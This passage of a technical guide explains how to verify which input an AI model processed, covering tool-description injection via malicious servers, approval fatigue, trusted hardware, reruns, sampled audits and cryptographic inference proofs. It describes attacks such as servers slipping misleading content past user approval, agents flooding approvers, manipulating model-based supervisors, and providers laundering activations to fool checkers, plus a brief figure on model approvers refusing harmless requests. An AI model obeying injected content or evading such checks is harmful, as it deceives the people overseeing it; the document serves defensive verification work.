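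Rashidi tested eight ways for a malicious server to put misleading content into a model's input. All eight reached the model without forcing a new approval, and one left no visible sign in the approval window. Three independently developed server libraries gave the same results, so the cause appears to be the protocol and not a mistake in one program. The tests used Rashidi's own client application, and a commercial product could add stricter checks.

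Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in a feature that lets a server ask the user for confirmation. The server writes the question, and the software they tested passed it on unchanged. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical confirmation requests. The protocol's rules already direct sensitive confirmations to a separate mode.

An application can close both gaps without waiting for a new version of the protocol. It can show the description with its invisible characters marked, record its digest when the user approves, and compare digests every time the server sends the description again. If the digests differ, the application withholds the new version from the model and shows the user only the changes. Some servers update often, and people won't reread a page of instructions to find one new sentence.

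### Do people read what they approve?

The best available evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallets, where a careless signature can cost money immediately. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced users. Before signing, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few look at the expiry date or other technical fields. Asked what they trust, 64% named a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on data they could verify.

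Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests. Forty percent were willing to sign one that imitated a phishing attack, and participants' average confidence in that decision was 3.8 out of 5. They were about as willing to sign a request for unlimited spending (40%) as an ordinary one (43%).

Clearer displays can help. In a third study, 64 people used an imitation of the MetaMask wallet, and another 64 used a version with a plain-language summary, highlighted fields and color-coded warnings. The second group recognized risky requests more accurately and reported less mental effort. The study doesn't show which of the three additions caused the improvement. The participants had no money at stake, two thirds had a background in IT, and each saw only six requests. People who approve documents all day may behave differently.

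Agents can produce far more than six requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. A single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts, and users start to click "OK" automatically. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions but also approves future actions that nobody has seen. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a human approver and found that an agent flooding it with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though their system limits such floods.

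A language model could do the first reading. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action, and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual details. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Wang and colleagues oppose leaving the decision to a model because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate its supervisor. Neither group measured how often people catch a false approval request.

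The wallet studies suggest that the manager would have a fair chance of catching the budget error if the review page showed $1,000 and 1000000 side by side, because people look at amounts first. She would be more likely to miss a dropped condition such as "subject to board approval". A company can measure how often reviewers catch mismatches by occasionally adding a known one to a review and counting how many reviewers report it before they sign.

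## Proving which input the model processed

Suppose the provider's log contains a prompt with a total of 1000, but the customer suspects that the model received 1000000. The provider's signature on the log entry would add little. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The customer needs evidence that a dishonest provider couldn't easily fabricate, which can come from the hardware that ran the model, from someone who reruns the request, or from a cryptographic proof.

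### Trusted hardware

To show which input a model processed, a trusted execution environment and the program inside it can work together as follows:

1. While the program loads, the hardware computes a digest of it, called a *measurement*. This should cover everything that affects the model's input or output, including the chat template, the tokenizer and the weights.
2. The program generates a pair of signing keys. The private key never leaves the protected area.
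3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old attestation. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
4. The customer checks the hardware's signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the measurement with the one she expects.
5. For each request, the program computes a digest of the token sequence, runs the model, and signs that digest together with a digest of the output.

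Anyone who has the tokens, the output and these signatures can check that they match, which shows that a particular program reported receiving this input and returning this output. Whether the report is true depends on the program, so someone has to inspect its code and confirm that the code produces the expected measurement. If the program computes the input digest before another step shortens the prompt, the hardware will still correctly attest to the program, but the signed digest won't match the input the model processed.

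The method adds little computing time. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of its AI features. Apple publishes measurements of the servers' software, and a user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches a published measurement. This gives the user evidence about the software before any data leaves the device. But Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after answering, so an investigator couldn't use them months later to find out which total the model received.

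According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in June 2025 in which a chip measures every stage of a server's startup, and a key server releases keys only if the measurements match. The two companies called the design a sketch of early research. noze concludes that a company can still show an auditor only a log from a production service.

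### Attacks on the memory of protected machines

The attestation is reliable only if the hardware's signing key stays secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published two attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to get around the protections of Intel and AMD processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, and recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for software that isn't running in a protected area.

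Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's white paper on the H100's protections similarly lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope, noze reports.

How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. A provider that rents servers from a cloud company would need that company's help to attach a device to the memory, while a provider that runs its own data center already has access. Trusted hardware is therefore good evidence of what the model processed if the concern is a dishonest employee who can only change software, but weaker evidence if the concern is a provider with its own data center.

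### Running the request again

A second method needs no special hardware. Someone who has the model runs the recorded input through it and compares the output tokens or *activations* (the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token) with those the provider returned.

TOPLOC, one such method, stores a record of the largest activations near the end of the computation. Song gives the record's size as 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes per 1,000 tokens. Because the checker has the provider's answer, the model can process the prompt and answer together in one pass, which is much faster than regenerating the answer token by token.

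Another method, DiFR, can compare either activations or tokens. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the provider and the checker first agree on a *seed*, a number that determines the random choices. If the provider was honest, the checker's rerun should then pick nearly the same tokens. According to Song, DiFR almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

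The checker needs the weights, the full prompt and, for comparing tokens, the seed. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the check once the provider discloses the rest. An ordinary customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt, so she has to rely on an auditor who gets them from the provider.

*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a way to share this work among several checkers. The provider puts all its intermediate results in Merkle trees and publishes the roots. An unpredictable function then selects positions in the computation, and any checker can rerun those parts and challenge a mismatch. The design needs only one honest checker, but that checker must have the model.

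### Why honest results differ

Even an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same activations, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

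A model adds billions of numbers, and the order can depend on the type of processor and on how many other requests it is handling. A different order can slightly change the result. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that these small differences can change which token the model picks, and one changed token affects every token after it.

The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and choosing the limit is hard. Song calculated a separate limit for each step from the rounding errors the hardware is supposed to allow. In tests on two small models, using a setting that adds numbers with extra precision, none of 392,928 blocks of honest computation exceeded its limit. With the default setting of PyTorch, a common library for running models, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of layer in one model exceeded the limit, some by a factor of 31. An auditor who didn't know about the setting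 could accuse an honest provider of cheating.

Software can avoid the problem by always adding numbers in the same order. Verde, a system that does this, gets identical results on different Nvidia processors, but Song reports that Verde's library makes inference on a single processor 58% to 98% slower.

### What a changed prompt does to the comparison

A token's activations depend on the tokens before it. If the provider claims that the prompt contained 1000 but the model received 1000000, the checker's activations will start to differ from the provider's at that number. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lists changed prompts among the things TOPLOC can detect. A small change, such as an added zero-width space, could be harder to detect if its effect is no larger than the rounding differences the check allows.

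A dishonest provider could also prepare matching activations. Song describes a trick called *laundering*, in which the provider generates an answer with a cheap model and then runs the finished answer through the real one. The same trick could hide a changed prompt:

1. The provider adds a secret instruction to the customer's prompt and generates an answer.
2. It runs the original prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass.
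3. It records the activations from the second run.

A checker who reruns the original prompt with the same answer will get matching activations, even though the answer came from a different prompt. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the model would have picked the same tokens given the original prompt and the agreed seed. Because this test depends on the seed, the provider shouldn't be the one to choose it.

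Comparing tokens has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a change to the input. If the question is whether the budget needs board approval, the model may answer "Yes" with either total. The output tokens would then match, and only comparing activations could detect the change.

### How many requests to check

Rerunning every request would cost almost as much as running the service twice, so auditors check a random sample. Let p be the share of records that someone has altered and k the number of records checked. One random check misses the altered records with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

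1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are altered and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of checking at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the size of the log. For a service with a million requests, 300 checks cover 0.03% of the total.

| Share of records altered | Chance with 100 checks | Chance with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
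| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that every check of an altered record reveals the change. If a check reveals it only half the time, the effective share of altered records falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks have about a 78% chance of finding a problem.

The same formula gives the risk of a false alarm. If rounding differences cause one honest record in 1,000 to fail, an auditor who checks 300 honest records has a 26% chance of finding at least one apparent forgery. The auditor therefore needs a procedure for investigating a failed check before accusing anyone.

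The provider must also commit to all its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it can correct just those. A provider that can influence the selection can keep trying until the sample misses the altered records. In an experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, if each sample had a 5% chance of missing the altered records, a provider would succeed after 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the auditor or a public source of random numbers determine the selection after the provider has committed.

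Sampling works well for detecting a provider that often alters inputs, but it is unlikely to show whether the provider altered the manager's own budget. In a log of a million requests, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including hers. If her request is in dispute, the auditor should check it directly.

### Capturing the input outside the operator's control

A rerun can test only the input that someone recorded, and the provider usually controls the recorder. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes moving the recorder onto the network cable. The design is meant for an agreement on AI between rival countries that don't trust each other's chips.

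Each group of servers would exchange data with the outside only through monitored cables. A glass splitter copies the light in a cable to a simple device called a *network tap*, which computes digests of the traffic and sends only those to the foreign inspectors. The operator keeps the traffic itself. Later, the check proceeds as follows:

1. The inspectors choose some of the digests at random.
2. The operator puts the matching traffic into an isolated room inside its own data center.
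3. Computers belonging to each side check that the traffic matches the digests and reconstruct the requests and answers.
4. They run the model again and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. They release a result only if the computers of both sides agree.

The machine that reruns the model receives the input but not the recorded answer, so it can't copy the answer to pass the test.

If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a digest, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. Cankaya doesn't rely on trusted execution environments because a government is unlikely to trust a rival's chip industry. But the design still depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

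A tap on the cable to the servers would copy the input sent, so an operator couldn't log 1000 while sending 1000000, as they could with ordinary logs. The captured text depends on where the application assembles the prompt. If the chat template runs on the monitored servers, the cable carries only the customer's messages, and the rerun has to apply the same template.

Nobody has built the full system yet. Cankaya aims for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and lists unsolved problems such as splitting the light reliably at the speeds of the fastest cables. An ordinary customer could hardly demand such an installation, though a regulator might.

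### The relation that a proof establishes

Cryptographic proofs replace trust in hardware or auditors with mathematics. The provider first publishes C_W, a commitment to the model's weights W. Solberg writes the model as a function F with three inputs: the weights, the prompt x and the seed r. For an output y, the proof establishes that the provider knows weights W such that

C_W is a commitment to W, and y = F(W, x, r)

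The checker needs C_W, x, r, y and the proof, but not the weights. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker also learns nothing about W beyond the truth of this statement.

A checker can verify a large computation with far less work than repeating it. For example, recomputing the matrix product Y = WX takes about 550 billion multiplications of numbers when the matrices have 8,192 rows and columns. The checker can instead choose a random row of numbers u and compare uY with (uW)X, which takes about 200 million. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Lim and Yong attribute this test to Freivalds, who published it in 1977.

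In this simple form, the checker needs access to W. A full proof system uses related methods on committed values, so the provider can answer the random challenges without handing over the matrices. The system also has to cover every other operation in the model.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a lighter arrangement in which a client delegates the large multiplications to a server and checks the results as it goes. For Llama 4, a Meta model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes of data, including the table that turns tokens into numbers. The server does no work beyond running the model. This suits a customer who wants to verify a request while it runs, but someone who joins a dispute later would need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the customer's client.

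Most proof systems can't prove ordinary inference, because its results vary with rounding. They replace the model with a version that uses only integers and always gives the same result. The provider then has to serve this version to customers, or the proof won't match the answers they received. On a standard set of texts, the integer version of Solberg's test model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong measured about 85% agreement for theirs. On two question-answering benchmarks, Solberg's integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so different wording doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

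A proof of this relation also doesn't show what else the provider ran. A provider could run the model on several prompts and prove the result for only one of them. The proof establishes that the model gives this answer for this prompt, which is normally what the customer needs to know.

### Full and sampled proofs

A full proof covers every step of the computation. Because a sampled proof covers only some steps, it takes less compute but can miss a change.

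Lim and Yong divide the model's computation into consecutive chunks. The provider commits to the numbers passed from each chunk to the next, and only then learns which chunks it has to prove. It always has to prove the first, which connects the public prompt to the computation, and the last, which connects the computation to the answer. In their largest test, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the provider proved these two chunks and three others chosen at random from the remaining 161.

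Proving both ends of the computation doesn't establish that the answer came from the prompt. Suppose a dishonest provider has two prompts of the same length, the approved one and a secret one. It could process the approved prompt correctly up to the middle of the model, switch to the numbers computed from the secret prompt, and continue correctly to the end. Only the chunk where it switched would be false. Three chunks chosen at random from 161 would include that one with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. Catching the switch with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits of the same computation.

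*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that checks a random path through the model. The provider commits to all the activations in a Merkle tree. The checker picks one number in the output, verifies that it follows from the numbers in the layer before, picks one of those, and continues back to the input. An early version tested numbers at random places, but false results often showed up only in the late layers, so many of the tests missed them. Following a path also ties the output to the input, which the provider can't alter.

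This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the formal guarantee covers only cases where the provider uses a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the activations and none succeeded, but they haven't proved that every such attack would fail. They also don't claim that the method can detect a small change in the prompt.

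Song's system also samples the computation. By default, a provider could get just under half of the computation in each category wrong, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, but they would not reliably catch a provider that changed one number in a budget summary. The limits can be made stricter, but lowering them from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

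Song also acknowledges an unusual attack in which the provider erases most of the model's computation on the prompt partway through its layers. The system could accept a proof even though the later layers had processed almost nothing from the document. How this would affect the model's answers is unknown.

### What proofs cost in 2026

The table compares four systems: SLP by Lim and Yong, Sable by Solberg, FlashProve by Anthropic, and FlashProve-Next, an independent project by Song.

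| System | Model tested | What the provider proved | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLP | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Every step for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 153 random samples from one reply | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
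| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | 21 s |

The developers measured their own systems, and the papers on the first three are preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The table gives FlashProve's figures as *Maverick* and Solberg quote them. It doesn't rank the systems, because they ran on different hardware and proved different things.

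The 10.1-millisecond verification time in Song's summary is for a small reference computation, not a full reply. Preparing the FlashProve-Next proof took 570 seconds in total, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song's larger test, with a 4-billion-parameter model, used six samples, far too few for the intended level of security.

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running its integer model. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for renting the processor. That is cheap for checking a disputed budget but expensive for every message in a busy chat service. Song suggests committing to every reply and proving about 1% of them.

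Sable and SLP also lack zero knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models and trusted auditors. SLP's developers generated the parameters for its test themselves. Whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs, so a real service would need to generate them in a way outsiders can trust.

TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues, reports its time overhead relative to normal inference, so it is hard to put in the same table. For Llama 2, the overhead is 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the checker. The provider commits to the activations and later reveals selected ones, with short proofs that they match the commitment. The checker concentrates on the layers that matter most for the output. The probability of missing a wrong answer depends on which points the checker selects, and matching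 a commitment doesn't show where the committed numbers came from. The system therefore gives a weaker assurance than a full proof in exchange for its low overhead, and it too needs a trusted party to generate its parameters.

### Text, template and tokens

A proof about "the prompt" may start at different points. In SLP, the first chunk ties the computation to public tokens. Lim and Yong rely on a separate registry to record which tokenizer turned the text into those tokens. Without that record, a valid proof could apply to the wrong text. For example, a proof for the Kinyarwanda medical classifier that had lost its tokenizer would have correctly certified that the model processed a row of identical "unknown" tokens.

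A customer can close this gap by running the tokenizer herself and comparing the tokens. She needs the exact tokenizer version and the chat template.

Song's design starts earlier, with the request that the customer sends. The proof covers four steps:

1. The software encodes the request in one fixed form. It keeps the exact Unicode characters and distinguishes an empty field from a missing one.
2. The template arranges the request into labeled segments, such as text, tool results and control markers.
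3. The tokenizer processes each segment separately, so tokens can't merge across a boundary.
4. The model receives the resulting tokens.

Only control segments can produce the special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends, so text in a document that resembles such a marker can't start a new message. But since the encoding preserves every character, a zero-width space in the request remains, and the proof certifies it along with the visible text.

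The customer also includes a fresh random number in each request. Without it, the provider could answer a repeated question with an old reply and its proof.

With both trusted hardware and reruns, it matters whether the evidence starts from the text or the tokens. If the tokenizer runs outside the protected program, the attestation covers only the tokens the program receives. An auditor who reruns a request from its text has to use the provider's template and tokenizer, or the activations may differ even if nobody tampered with the input.

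### Proving a hidden prompt without showing it

Many providers add a system prompt that they don't want customers to read. They can still commit to it. Let h be the hidden prompt and z a long random value that stops outsiders from testing guesses. The provider joins the two and publishes their digest:

C_h = H(h ‖ z)

For each request, the provider proves that it knows some h and z that match C_h, and that the model produced the output from h combined with the customer's prompt. The zero-knowledge proof uses h and z as secret inputs, so the checker sees neither.

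Song's system works this way. It pads the hidden prompt to a fixed length so that the proof doesn't reveal the prompt's actual length. In one test, the proof covered an 11-token hidden prompt, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token visible answer. In another, the checking program rejected a reply after the provider changed the hidden prompt.

A provider has to publish a new commitment to change its system prompt. Customers can see that something has changed, and an auditor can later check whether two requests ran under the same hidden prompt.

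The customer can verify only consistency. Suppose the hidden prompt instructs the model to treat all amounts as thousands. The provider commits to that prompt, uses it faithfully and issues a valid proof for every reply. The manager can confirm that the model processed her text and the committed prompt, but she can't know that the prompt changes the meaning of her text, so the model could read her extracted total of 1000000 as a billion dollars without her knowing.

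Someone has to read the hidden prompt to rule this out. The provider could show h and z to an auditor, who checks them against C_h and reports whether the prompt affects amounts. Customers then have to trust the auditor's judgment, but the commitment prevents the provider from showing the auditor one prompt and using another. The provider could also prove a simple property, such as the absence of the word "thousands", without disclosing the prompt. Like any filter, this check could miss an instruction that uses other words.

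### Three certificates for the budget

Suppose the colleague's assistant extracts 1000000 from the spreadsheet and sends it to a provider that offers all three kinds of evidence. The attested program's signed input digest matches a prompt with 1000000 but not one with 1000. An auditor who reruns the request with 1000000 gets the recorded activations and the same summary. A full proof of inference is valid for the prompt with 1000000, and the check fails if one digit of the prompt is changed.

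This evidence clears the provider. The total must have changed before the request arrived, so investigators can examine the extractor next. The evidence doesn't help the manager show that she approved $1,000, because it doesn't include the page that Excel displayed.

The company could also run the extractor inside the trusted execution environment. The program would then sign digests of the spreadsheet, the extracted text and the summary. An auditor could confirm that the summary came from exactly the file the manager had approved and that nobody had tampered with it on the way. But the total would still be a thousand times the one on her screen, even though the attestation was correct at every step.

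To connect this evidence to a person, the company needs the manager's signed approval of the extracted text. An auditor can then check that the digest she signed matches the text in the attestation, the rerun or the proof. The signature and the evidence have to cover the same form of the input, so if she signed the text and the provider's proof covers only tokens, the auditor first has to apply the template and tokenizer to her text and find the result in the proven sequence. A match still doesn't show that she noticed the extra zeros.
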